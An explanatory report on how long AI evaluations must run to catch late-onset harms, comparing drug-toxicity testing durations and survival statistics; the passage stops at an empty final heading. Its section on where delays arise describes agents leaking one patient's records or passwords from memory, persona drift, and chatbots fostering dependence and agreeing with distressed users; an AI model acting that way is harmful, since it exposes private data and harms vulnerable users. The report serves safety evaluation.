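# How long an evaluation must run to reveal late-onset harms in AI systems

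## What is a late-onset harm?

A late-onset harm is one that is impossible or very unlikely when someone starts using a product and becomes more likely as use continues. For example, drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, can cause tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements, but seldom do so early in treatment. AI systems can also cause late-onset harms. A chatbot's hundredth reply to a distressed user may be worse than its first. An agent, a language model that uses tools to work through tasks on its own, may handle an office's mail for months before it sends one client's details to another. An evaluation (an organised test of how a system behaves) finds such a harm only if it runs long enough for the harm to appear.

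Many evaluations are short. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics measures, notes that harms often emerge gradually, while many of the measures capture a single point in time. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for their users' well-being, argues that tests of single replies give a strong signal about how good a reply seems at first but a weak one about its later effects. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) points out that testers who grade a conversation turn by turn can pass every turn while danger builds up across the whole conversation.

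### The basic terms

Suppose someone buys walking boots that feel fine in the shop but raise a blister after eight kilometres. The walking is the *exposure*, the amount of contact that can cause the harm. Eight kilometres is the *onset time*, the exposure at which the harm first appears in this wearer. A related term in toxicology is the latent period, which IUPAC's *Glossary of Terms Used in Toxicology* defines as the time from the onset of exposure to the first signs of disease. The *test length* is the longest exposure that the testers observe in any one wearer, which is five minutes if customers only walk around the shop for five minutes. A heavy rucksack would raise the *dose*, the intensity of the exposure, without making the walk longer. For a chatbot or an agent, the counterpart of one walk is a *run*, which is one continuous conversation or working session from start to finish.

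The *hazard* is the probability that the blister appears in the next kilometre, given that it has not appeared yet. With these boots it is close to zero at first and then climbs. A *survival curve* shows the share of wearers who are still free of blisters at each kilometre. Here it stays flat for a while and then drops. Both ideas come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics for studying the time until an event. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) introduces it for cancer research, where the event is often a relapse or a death.

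A hazard can also fall before it rises. *Changes in Risk of Immediate Adverse Reactions to Iodinated Contrast Media* followed 973 liver-cancer patients who had never received contrast medium, a substance that makes organs visible on a scan. Their estimated hazard of a bad reaction fell gradually until around the tenth administration, then rose. If the study had stopped at the tenth administration, its results would have suggested that the substance became safer with use.

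Suppose a wearer takes the boots off after five kilometres without a blister. We know only that her onset time lies beyond five kilometres. Statisticians call this *censoring*, meaning that observation ends before the harm has appeared. As Clark and colleagues note, a censored time underestimates the true one, so treating five kilometres as her onset time would make the boots look worse than they are, while treating her as proof that they never cause blisters would make them look better than they are. Standard methods can use such incomplete records, but only if the people who leave early are as likely to come to harm later as the people who stay. That condition fails if wearers go home because they feel a sore spot coming on, leaving only the walkers with tough feet. Pharmacologists call the people who remain "healthy survivors". Susceptible patients react and stop taking the drug, so the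 risk in the group then appears to fall.

In pharmacology, *Joining the DoTS* (Aronson and Ferner, 2003) proposed classifying drug reactions by time course and patient susceptibility as well as by dose. Among the categories in Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Adverse drug reactions*, a *late* reaction occurs "rarely or not at all at first" and becomes more likely with continued or repeated exposure. This report uses "late-onset" in that sense. The narrower category of *delayed* reactions covers those that appear some time after the exposure, even if the patient has already stopped taking the drug, such as cancers in women whose mothers took diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy.

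### Late and rare are different problems

Suppose one pair of boots in a thousand leaves the factory with a nail through the sole, which the buyer will feel at the first step. If 3,000 customers each try on a different pair for five minutes, at least one of them will very probably find a nail, but none will get a blister. Together they will have walked for 250 hours, but each will have walked for only five minutes, which is too short for a blister to form.

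A rare harm can occur in the first minute of a run, and evaluators find it by making more runs. Finding a late-onset harm requires longer runs. If the harm has zero probability early on, no number of runs that stop too early will reveal it. An enormous number of short runs may turn up a stray case if the early probability is very low but not zero, but they will measure only that early rate, not how far it later rises.

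Drug regulators treat rare harms and late harms as separate problems. In *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995), a guideline for medicines intended for long-term use, FDA does not expect trials to characterise events that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, a limit that reflects the number of patients studied. FDA separately asks for some patients to stay on the drug for a full year, because some serious reactions may occur only after six months.

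Many harms are both late and rare. One example is optic neuritis, an inflammation of the nerve behind the eye, in patients who take drugs for drug-resistant tuberculosis. *Safety Profile of Medicines Used for the Treatment of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis*, which draws on the World Health Organization's database of suspected reactions, counts only 28 reports of it among roughly 7,500 reactions, with a median onset of 302 days into treatment. Voluntary reports cannot give the rate among all patients, so "rare" here means rare among reported reactions. To find a harm of this kind in a trial, researchers would need to follow many patients for most of a year each. The total observation time is the number of patients multiplied by the length of follow-up. Similarly, if an AI agent goes wrong in one run out of a thousand, and only after three days, its testers need thousands of runs that each last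 more than three days.

### Where the delay arises

The hazard rises only if something changes between the first hour and the hundredth. In AI systems, this change can happen in three places.

One thing that changes over a long run is the model's context, the accumulated text from which it produces each reply. This includes the user's messages, the model's own answers and any tool output. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same during a conversation. But at turn 100 the model is working from a very different input than at turn 1, and its behaviour may show *drift*, a gradual change as the run grows longer. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with an open-weight model, Qwen 3 32B, with 100 conversations for each kind of topic. They tracked the model's internal activity along a scale from its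 usual assistant character to something unlike it. The model stayed within its usual range during coding and writing, but moved far outside it when the simulated user worked through emotional troubles or asked about AI self-awareness. Drift can lead to harm, though it is not itself a harm.

Harm can also be delayed when information persists between sessions. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, distinguish an agent's short-term context from its long-term stores, which carry information from one task to another. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, illustrate the danger with an assistant in a medical practice. Over several months, it stores notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Then Patient B, also diabetic, asks about medication, and the agent retrieves A's records and copies them into its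 reply to B. There is no attacker, and each act of storage was harmless. Files can cause similar harm. In another of their examples, a coding agent writes itself a note on how to run a routine check, follows the note in a later session and exposes passwords. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how maintaining a memory by repeatedly summarising it may slowly distort a user's stored preference.

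Finally, the change can take place in the user. The model may behave on day 40 exactly as it did on day 1, while its user has come to depend on it. *Position* reports that the families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal from others, lost sleep and mounting grandiosity, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. These accounts cannot show how common the pattern is or how much of it the chatbot caused, but they do show why someone reading the transcripts would have trouble spotting the harm. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty as characteristic of harms that build up over many turns, because a reviewer cannot necessarily flag any one output as wrong. For that reason, *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for the field to measure changes in users' behaviour over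 time as well as the text that models generate.

### Turns, hours, sessions and weeks

The right unit for measuring exposure depends on where the delay arises. A model's context grows with the number of turns, or more precisely tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Its memory fills up as sessions and stored items accumulate. An agent that works alone may run for hours without input from its user. People change over calendar weeks, during which they also sleep, work, and see or stop seeing their friends.

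A test can therefore be long by one measure and short by another. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied long sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. One session contained 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. A test of "1,000 interactions" would cover four fifths of that session if an interaction meant a user turn, but only about a tenth if it meant an agent step. Similarly, a volunteer who chats with a companion app for five minutes a day over four weeks talks to it for a total of two hours and twenty minutes, which a heavy user can do in an evening.

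Simulation further separates the time a test represents from the time it takes to run. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had six language models act as companions to simulated children, adolescents and young adults. The software updated these users' psychological states over 30 simulated days, and the risk estimates settled after about 20 days, or 140 turns. That is a long test by the standard of most chatbot evaluations, but no real users took part, so the result depends on how accurately the software simulates the effects of a month on a young person.

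Calendar time is also misleading because the world changes while the test runs. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, from January 2000 to August 2001, when the company was nearing collapse. Violations accumulated over the months, but they also did so for an agent with no memory, because the mail itself was growing in volume and sensitivity. To isolate the effect of exposure, the researchers froze copies of the agent's memory after different numbers of interactions and gave each copy the same set of requests. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory handled the same request safely and the unsafe content could be traced to the memory. By this measure, violations still rose as memory filled. The trend is more informative than the rates themselves, because the researchers chose many of the requests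 for having caused trouble in a pilot. Randomly chosen requests showed the same rise at lower rates.

### What decides the length of a test

How long a test must run depends on when the harm starts, how much the start time varies between runs or people, and whether the harm reverses.

A typical onset time is a poor guide without the variation around it. In the tuberculosis data, the median reaction began after 61 days, but a quarter began after more than 161. A trial that stopped at the median would have missed half the reactions. For AI companions, Shen and colleagues report that the timing differs between models and between age groups. Much of the risk from Gemini-3.1-pro and GPT-4o appeared early, while GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2.5 needed longer observation, and new problems kept appearing late in the month with simulated adolescents. Their measure counts the trials whose average safety score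 is still at or above the first day's score. By day 30, between 37.5% and 55.6% of trials met that condition, depending on the model. But scores that only fluctuated around a constant level could also leave roughly half the trials below their first-day score, so this measure alone is weak evidence that behaviour worsened, and even weaker evidence of when it did.

Late onset is also different from persistence. IUPAC's *chronic toxicity* entry gives the term two senses, one for effects that follow long exposure and one for effects that last a long time, whether or not they began at once. The drift that Ding and colleagues measured illustrates the difference. It was often present at the earliest point they checked, and it persisted after automatic summaries shortened the context. Yet on nearly all the models they measured, inserting one short exchange restored the usual assistant manner. By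 contrast, once a patient has read another patient's medical record, the disclosure cannot be undone.

To learn whether a harm fades, testers need a *recovery period*, when they keep observing after exposure has stopped. Some harms first appear then, such as the withdrawal reactions that patients can suffer when they stop taking a drug after prolonged treatment. IUPAC's *delayed effect* (2025) entry describes such effects as consequences that follow a latent period after exposure has ended.

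A clean result from a short test is therefore hard to interpret. The system may be safe, or the harm may begin after the test ended, be too rare to appear in the number of runs, or depend on a kind of exposure that the testers did not extend, as when they hold thousands of long conversations but give the system no memory between them. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and that an ordinary significance test can never support a conclusion of "no effect". A clean result gives information only about the exposure that testers observed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) asks providers to state which patterns of interaction, populations and follow-up periods their safety evidence covers. From a statement such as "No harm in 500 conversations of up to 30 turns", readers can see how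 much was tested and that no conversation ran past 30 turns.

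## How did drug testing settle on six and nine months?

Before people take a new drug for years, its maker usually gives it to rats for six months and to dogs or monkeys for nine. This is probably the most developed practice for deciding how long to test for late-onset harms. Regulators in the main drug markets already agreed on six months for rodents, but they disagreed about larger animals. The American authorities wanted at least 12 months, the European and Japanese authorities accepted six, and they settled on nine.

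### What the animals are for

In a repeated-dose toxicity study, researchers give groups of animals a drug repeatedly for weeks or months, at several dose levels. They weigh the animals, watch for signs such as tremors or vomiting, and afterwards examine the organs under a microscope. Pigott's *Animal Studies for Prediction of Chronic Toxicity* says the longest studies aim to give the substance for long enough that chronic effects can develop, and recommends examinations at intervals to follow their progress. Examining whole organs at intervals requires more animals, because pathologists generally need a dead animal to do it and so cannot examine the same rat's liver at both month six and month 12.

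Regulators ask for tests in two mammalian species, one of them a non-rodent, because no single species reliably shows how a drug will affect people. In *CSL-Tox*, Naga, Dimitrakopoulou and colleagues (2023) analysed 43 drugs from the Swiss company Roche. One drug caused abnormalities in rodents after four, 13 and 26 weeks, but none in non-rodents at any point. A company that had tested only non-rodents would have missed the problem however long it ran the study. It is still unclear whether the longest studies need both species, and NC3Rs, a British centre that works to reduce animal testing, is collecting company data on the question.

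### How nine months came about

The search for a common figure began in 1991 at the first conference of ICH, a body in which regulators and drug companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on technical requirements. *Duration of Acute and Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (Spindler and Van Cauteren, 2013) describes the disagreement over how long studies in non-rodents should last. A company that wanted to sell a drug in all three regions could end up running a six-month study and a 12-month study, with much of the second repeating the first.

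Each authority reviewed its own records to see whether a single duration would do. The three authorities then jointly examined the 16 cases that warranted a closer comparison of six-month and 12-month data. ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998) reports the outcomes but does not name the drugs or give the number of cases for each outcome. In some cases, the extra six months revealed nothing new. In others, the regulators could not agree whether the studies were similar enough in design to attribute their different findings to duration. In "a number of cases", findings absent at six months had appeared by 12, and the regulators concluded that a nine-month study would, or could, have detected them. They did not agree on whether these findings mattered for patients.

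This account gives solid evidence that some effects in non-rodents become visible only after six months, but the choice of nine months is a judgement. An effect that is absent at month six and present at month 12 began somewhere between the two, and a nine-month study catches it only if it began in the first half of that interval. If onset times were spread evenly across those six months, nine months of dosing would catch half of the effects. The regulators may have had reasons to think that the effects began early in the interval, but the guideline cites no nine-month studies, and the words "or could" suggest some doubt. The 12-month studies also could not reveal effects that begin after month 12.

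The rest of the decision was a compromise. Nine is halfway between six and 12, and ICH's stated aim was to end duplicate testing and save animals, money and labour while protecting public health. The European Union kept its own position, since a directive already allowed six-month studies there. The guideline leaves room for longer and shorter studies, since 12-month studies are "usually not necessary" and studies shorter than nine months may be enough. The three regions agreed that each would accept a nine-month study, which is a weaker agreement than a shared belief that harms appear by month nine.

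ICH's steering committee endorsed the text on 2 September 1998. The FDA had invited comments on a draft the year before and received none. It published the final version as S4A in June 1999.

### What later comparisons found

Drug companies have since compared short and long studies of the same drugs. *Role of chronic toxicology studies in revealing new toxicities* (Galijatovic-Idrizbegovic, Miller and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 59 studies of Merck's drug compounds, each lasting more than three months. Twelve of them, six in rodents and six in non-rodents, revealed harms that studies of three months or less had missed. For three compounds, the new findings contributed to the decision to end development.

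Roche's data include fewer late findings. For three of 43 drugs, Naga and colleagues found new adverse effects that appeared only in the long studies. One was an infected skin lesion in a single animal, which the drug probably did not cause. Another was a drop in prostate weight in a 39-week study. The animals were young when dosing began, and the effect appeared only as they matured. The longer study caught it partly because the animals had reached a different stage of life, which is a separate reason for running long studies. The sample is biased because it includes only drugs that survived early testing and went on to a long study.

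Harms can also disappear over time. Naga and colleagues cite a comparison of 39 drug candidates in which longer studies revealed 31 new organ toxicities, while 29 toxicities from the early studies had resolved. A researcher who looked only at the end of a long study would therefore miss many early harms, which is another reason for Pigott's examinations at intervals.

This evidence supports testing at least some drugs for more than three months. It doesn't show that nine months is better than eight or ten, because the companies compared short studies with long ones in general.

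### When regulators want more or less

FDA's *Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999) accepted nine months for most drugs but listed exceptions. Six months may be enough for drugs against migraine, herpes, erectile dysfunction or bacterial infections, because patients take them for short periods even when the condition lasts for years. Six months may also be enough for drugs against life-threatening diseases, such as chemotherapy for advanced cancer, when doctors already have substantial long-term data from people that covers the period a longer animal study would have covered.

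In two other cases, FDA leaned towards 12 months. The first was a drug for long-term use that had been tested only in short human trials, with its benefit measured by a surrogate marker, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Some AIDS drugs of the time were like this. Patients would take such a drug for years, but the trials had followed people for only a short time, so FDA had to rely more on the animal study. The second was the first drug to act on a new molecular target, because there was no earlier drug of its kind that might have revealed slow harms over years on the market.

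Across these cases, the length depends on how much exposure patients will accumulate and how much other evidence covers the later months. FDA did not base the exceptions on the drug's own onset times, because nobody knows them before a long study. Researchers can sometimes make an informed guess, though. *Long-Term Safety of PEGylated Coagulation Factor VIII* describes two rat studies of a haemophilia treatment, both sponsored by the drug company Novo Nordisk. The researchers chose 26 weeks of dosing for one to meet the regulatory requirement. They chose 52 weeks for the other because similar compounds, which also carry a polymer called PEG, had shown effects that they wanted to check for. Both studies included a recovery period after dosing stopped.

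Experience with a class of drugs can also justify a shorter test. Antibodies usually bind to one chosen target and cause fewer unexpected effects than small molecules do. Naga and colleagues cite an analysis of 142 antibodies in which six-month studies uncovered adverse findings for only 13%, compared with 71% for studies of up to three months. FDA's *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, which lists cases where the agency is open to less animal testing, keeps six and nine months as the standard for small-molecule drugs. For antibodies with a single target, companies may consider whether three months would provide the relevant information.

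### How long people may take the drug

The length of animal studies also limits how long human trials can run. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M3(R2) on non-clinical safety studies* (2009), animals should generally receive a drug for at least as long as the people in a trial will, up to the six- and nine-month maximums. The requirements rise again before a company can sell the drug.

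| How long people take the drug | Animal studies before a trial | Animal studies before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| 2 weeks to 1 month | As long as the trial | 3 months |
| 1 to 3 months | As long as the trial | 6 months |
| 3 to 6 months | As long as the trial | 6 months in rodents, 9 in non-rodents |
| More than 6 months | 6 months in rodents, 9 in non-rodents | 6 months in rodents, 9 in non-rodents |

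A company planning a 12-week trial first needs 12 weeks of results from both animal species. In some circumstances it can begin a longer trial with three months of animal data, provided that the results of the full-length animal studies arrive before any participant goes past three months. A harm that appears late in the animals can then stop the trial before participants reach the same point. This is only a rough safeguard, because time in a rat is not equivalent to time in a person.

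The durations before sale are longer because far more people will take the drug, under less control than in a trial. EMA also considers how long people actually take a drug. Patients often take drugs for anxiety, hay fever or pain for much longer than the recommended few weeks. When experience shows such extended use, EMA suggests testing the drug as if doctors prescribed it for more than three months.

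The history of these rules is also somewhat arbitrary. ICH's *Non-Clinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials for Pharmaceuticals* (2000), an earlier version of the same guideline, called for six months of rodent data before a three-month late-stage trial in Europe, but only three months of data in the United States and Japan. The European Union still accepts six-month studies in non-rodents, while the United States and Japan normally expect nine months.

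The required animal studies don't get any longer for clinical trials that run past six months. A patient may take a blood-pressure drug for 30 years based on nine months of testing in dogs, perhaps a year of follow-up in some trial participants, and whatever doctors report after the drug goes on sale.

### Two years for cancer

Cancer usually develops too slowly for a nine-month study to detect. For drugs that people will take for a long time, companies have traditionally dosed rats for two years, which approximates a lifetime of exposure. *Current Assessment of the Effects of Environmental Chemicals on the Mammary Gland*, a review of chemical testing, gives a minimum length of 24 months for rats and 18 for mice. It attributes the success of these studies in finding mammary cancer partly to their length and partly to their group size, which is at least 50 animals of each sex, compared with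 about 10 to 20 in shorter studies. Larger groups matter because tumours can be rare as well as slow to appear.

Under M3, companies normally submit the results of the cancer study when they apply to sell the drug, so people can take it in trials before the results are available. A long human trial is not reason enough to demand them sooner, and for some serious diseases companies may complete the study after approval.

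In 2012, ICH began to revise S1B, its guideline on cancer testing, because regulators suspected that they could often predict the result of the two-year study. An earlier analysis of 182 compounds had looked for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in long-term rat studies, hormonal disturbance, and genetic damage. Of the compounds with none of these signs, 82% caused no tumours in the two-year study, and reviewers doubted that the tumours caused by the rest were relevant to people.

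Hindsight could have improved the results of such an analysis, so regulators arranged a fairer test. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes how, before they had any results from the two-year rat study, companies recorded their predictions and whether they thought the study was worth running. Regulators from up to five authorities assessed each case without knowing the company or the compound. In about 27% of the 45 cases with complete results, the regulators and the company all agreed that the rat study would add nothing.

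Twelve of the drugs had a regulator's rating of "highly likely not to be tumorigenic" in rats or people. Nine of these caused no tumours, two gave unclear results, and one, a heart drug, caused uterine cancer at about twice the exposure expected in patients. The treated rats in that drug's six-month study had heavier uteruses, but the company's assessment had not predicted the cancer. Bourcier and colleagues concluded that heavier reproductive organs may indicate a hormonal disturbance and call for further investigation.

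The revision, which ICH published in August 2022, allows a company to argue from a drug's biology and its shorter studies that a two-year rat study would add no value. Regulators could judge how far to trust such an argument because they had many completed two-year studies to check it against.

### What carries over to AI

AI testers have a large advantage over toxicologists because they can copy a run. They can save an agent's state after 1,000 steps, test the copy, and let the original continue. Measurements at step 1,000 and step 2,000 can then come from the same run, which would have settled much of the regulators' disagreement about whether their six-month and 12-month studies were comparable. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did something similar with frozen copies of an agent's memory. Testers can also replay a conversation with one message changed. They need to do this many times because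 a model's replies vary by chance, but they can separate the effect of length from the effect of content far more cleanly than toxicologists can in dogs.

Copying does not help when the change takes place in the user, because nobody can duplicate a person on day 30 or replay her month without the chatbot. Simulated users are the nearest equivalent of laboratory animals, but they are probably a worse stand-in. A dog's liver works much like a human liver, whereas a language model playing a lonely teenager can imitate how she writes but cannot lose sleep or stop seeing friends.

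AI testers also have less time. A drug's active molecule stays the same while it is on sale, so a nine-month study remains useful for decades. AI companies may replace a model within months or even weeks, and they change its instructions, tools and memory between releases. A nine-month study that began on a model's release day could easily end after most users had moved to its successor. Whether the findings still applied would depend on the cause of the harm. If an agent leaks records because its memory system mixes up clients' files, a new model with the same memory system may well leak them too. If the harm comes from one model's tendency to agree with distressed users, the next round of training could remove it or make it worse.

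The six- and nine-month durations are the hardest part of drug testing to transfer to AI. Regulators could look for a common duration because mammals share organs and much of their biochemistry, and because they had records of drugs with both six-month and 12-month results. Even so, they found only 16 cases worth examining jointly and could not agree on what those cases meant. AI testers have no comparable body of evidence, and the little that exists, such as the companion simulations by Shen and colleagues, suggests wide variation.

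By FDA's reasoning, a new AI model looks like the first drug at a new target, which calls for a longer study. A developer could object that its successive models are similar enough to form a class, as antibodies do, and that a good record for the class should allow shorter tests. That may be right, but someone would first have to run long tests on several generations of models and find that harms take about as long to appear in each. Even then, a new memory system or set of tools could put a model outside the class.

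The M3 rule does not depend on shared biology, and AI developers could apply it almost literally. If the longest test of an agent ran for 48 hours, the company could end every customer's session at 48 hours until it had results from longer tests. It could enforce that limit in software, whereas a drug regulator cannot make patients stop taking their hay-fever tablets. But the company would also have to limit exposure that builds up across sessions. An agent that starts a new session every 48 hours but keeps its memory will still go beyond what the testers observed, and so will a person who returns to the same chatbot every evening for a year.

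## What can a clean test of a given length rule out?

A company that ends every session at 48 hours because its longest test ran that long still has to decide what the test shows. If no harm occurred, the company can calculate a fairly exact upper limit on the probability of harm within 48 hours. The risk at hour 60 depends on how the hazard changes with exposure, and a test without harm provides almost no information about that change.

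### The rule of three

Suppose that p is the probability that a harm appears during a run of length T. One run then stays clean with probability 1 − p. If testers make n independent runs, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another, all of them stay clean with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a perfect record would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which that much luck would occur only 5% of the time:

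(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 100 clean runs the upper bound on p is about 3%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications. The paper credits the rule to the statistician Hanley and gives it for groups of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without cutting a bile duct cannot rule out a rate of one cut duct in every 17 operations.

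The bound holds with 95% confidence, meaning that if the true probability were above 3/n, a perfect record would have had at most a 5% chance. The chance that the true probability is below 3/n also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

The formula does not include T, the length of the runs. A thousand clean runs give a bound of 0.3% whether each run lasts a minute or a week, but the bound covers only the first minute in one case and the first week in the other. If a harm needs two hours to develop, a thousand one-hour runs will all be clean. The 0.3% bound is then correct for the first hour, but it does not apply to the system's risk in general.

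### Hazard and survival in formulas

To get from exposure before T to exposure after T, testers need the hazard. For exposure that comes in steps, such as turns, let hⱼ be the hazard at step j. A run is still clean after t steps only if it got through every one of them, so the survival curve is

S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

If the hazards at four successive turns are 0, 0, 1% and 5%, then S(4) = 1 × 1 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. For exposure that runs continuously, such as hours, the hazard h(t) is a rate per hour, and the product becomes

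S(t) = exp(−H(t))

H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the area under the hazard curve from the start to t. The probability of harm by t is 1 − S(t).

With these formulas, the probability that n runs of length T all stay clean is exp(−nH(T)). Setting this probability to 5% gives H(T) ≈ 3/n, which is the rule of three again. A clean test therefore limits the total hazard that builds up before T, but not the hazard after it. Two hazards can have the same total up to T even if one then stays flat while the other climbs.

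Real runs seldom all last equally long. Some finish their task early and others exhaust the budget, so their onset times are censored. The usual way to draw a survival curve from such records is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which uses each run for as long as the testers observed it. At each time tᵢ when a harm appears, the testers count the harms, dᵢ, and the runs that were still under observation and free of harm just before, nᵢ. Then

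Ŝ(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all tᵢ up to t

Suppose testers start ten agent runs. One leaks data at hour 10, and three stop without harm at hour 20 because the money runs out. Of the remaining six, one leaks at hour 30 and another at hour 40. The last four reach hour 48 without leaking. Multiplying the fraction of active runs that stayed clean at each leak gives 9/10 × 5/6 × 4/5, so an estimated 60% of runs would reach hour 48 without leaking and 40% would leak. Dividing three leaks by ten runs gives only 30%, because this counts the three unfinished runs as if they had stayed clean to the end. Leaving those runs out gives 43%, but that ignores the 20 clean hours from each.

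The curve ends at hour 48, and its last stretch rests on very few runs. The same problem can weaken a claim such as "no harm in 500 conversations of up to 30 turns". If only 20 of the 500 conversations reached the last few turns, the bound on harm during those turns is about 14%, not the 0.6% that the rule of three gives for all 500. A published result should therefore include the number of runs still going at each exposure, as medical survival curves often do.

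When no harm occurs in any run, the Kaplan–Meier estimate stays at 100%, and the standard formula gives it a margin of error of zero, as if the result were certain. The rule of three gives a more sensible margin.

### When many short runs can replace a long one

The *Weibull model*, named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull, is a common choice for times to failure because a single number, k, determines whether the hazard rises or falls. In this model,

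probability of harm by T = 1 − exp(−(T/η)^k)

The other number, η, sets the time scale. It is the exposure by which about 63% of runs have shown harm. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is above 1, the hazard rises with exposure, and with k = 3 it grows with the square of the exposure. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as exposure increases.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, testers need enough runs that the chance of all of them staying clean is only 5%. That requires n(T/η)^k ≈ 3, so

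n ≈ 3(η/T)^k

The table gives the number of runs for a harm with η = 1,000 hours, rounded up to whole runs, with the total run-hours in brackets.

| Length of each run | Rising hazard (k = 3) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 3,000,000 (30,000,000) | 300 (3,000) | 30 (300) |
| 100 hours | 3,000 (300,000) | 30 (3,000) | 10 (1,000) |
| 500 hours | 24 (12,000) | 6 (3,000) | 5 (2,500) |
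| 1,000 hours | 3 (3,000) | 3 (3,000) | 3 (3,000) |

Testers can replace a few long runs with many short ones without adding total hours only if the hazard does not rise. With a constant hazard, they need 3,000 run-hours however they divide them. With a falling hazard, short runs require fewer total hours, because most of the risk comes early. With a rising hazard, cutting the runs from 500 hours to 100 takes 125 times as many runs and 25 times as many total hours.

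A company might still choose the short runs. If it can run 3,000 copies of an agent at once, they will finish in about four days, while 24 runs of 500 hours take three weeks. Paying for 25 times as much computing to save 17 days could seem worthwhile before a launch. But the short runs can reveal the harm only because the Weibull hazard, even with k = 3, is slightly above zero from the first minute. They would find nothing if the harm could not occur before hour 200.

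A clean test alone reveals little about harm in longer runs. If all 3,000 runs of 100 hours stay clean, the upper bound on harm within 100 hours is 0.1%. Under the same Weibull model, making a run m times as long multiplies its cumulative hazard by m^k. The bound for 500-hour runs is therefore about 0.2% if k is 0.5, 0.5% if k is 1, 12% if k is 3, and 96% if k is 5. The clean test cannot show which of these applies, because testers estimate k from onset times and here they have none. They would have to take k from another source, such as measurements on earlier AI models, and assume that the new one behaves the same way.

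### Variation between people

Onset times also vary from person to person. Suppose that everyone who uses a certain companion app daily eventually becomes dependent on it, half of them by day 30, and that the onset times follow a *log-normal distribution*. This distribution has a long tail of late cases, and the natural logarithms of the onset times follow a normal bell curve with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.3, about two thirds of the users become dependent between day 22 and day 40. If σ is 0.8, about two thirds do so between day 13 and day 67.

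The day by which a given fraction of cases has appeared is

t = 30 × exp(zσ)

where z is the matching point on the normal curve, 1.645 for 95%. With the narrow spread, 95% of cases have appeared by day 49. With the wide spread, it takes until day 112. Testers who assumed the narrow spread and stopped at day 49, when the wide one was correct, would miss more than a quarter of the cases.

But a wide spread also makes the first case appear earlier. Among 100 users, the chance of at least one case reaches 95% once each person's probability of dependence reaches about 3%, by the rule of three, which corresponds to a z of about −1.89 on the normal curve. This happens on day 17 with the narrow spread and on day 7 with the wide one. Variation between people therefore shortens the test if testers only want to know whether the app can cause dependence at all, but lengthens it if they want to know how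 many users will end up dependent. A one-week trial might be enough to show that the app can cause dependence, but a clean one-week trial would be poor evidence of safety, because the spread might be narrow.

These figures apply only if everyone is susceptible. If only 10% are, a group of 100 takes about 26 days to reach a 95% chance of one case with the narrow spread, and about 20 days with the wide one. If only 2% are susceptible, a group of 100 never reaches 95%, because it has a 13% chance of containing no susceptible person. In that case, the testers need more people as well as more time.

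### Why an average hazard can mislead

Differences in susceptibility can also make a harm appear to fade with exposure. Suppose that 10% of an app's users are vulnerable and have a 10% chance of being harmed in any week, while the other 90% have a 0.1% chance. Nobody's risk changes over time. In the first week, the average risk is 1.1%. After 26 weeks, about 94% of the vulnerable users have been harmed. Nearly all the users who remain unharmed are from the less vulnerable group, so their average weekly risk is about 0.17%.

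Now suppose that the robust users' weekly hazard doubles over the same half-year, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The average hazard still falls, to about 0.27%, even though no user has become safer. Someone who fitted a Weibull model to these data would probably find a k below 1 and conclude that short tests are efficient, although the hazard has doubled for nine users in ten. The same effect produces the "healthy survivors" of drug studies.

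Runs of an AI agent can mislead in the same way if they cover a mixture of tasks, because the agent may fail quickly at the tasks it is poorly suited to, leaving the easier ones to dominate the later hours. Testers can check for this by repeating each task many times from the same starting state and drawing a separate survival curve for each task. In trials with people, they can draw separate curves only for groups they can identify in advance, such as age groups. If a trial excludes vulnerable people, as an ethics board might require for a companion app, it would miss the early harms and have to run long enough to catch the slower ones in everyone else.

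### Counting miles

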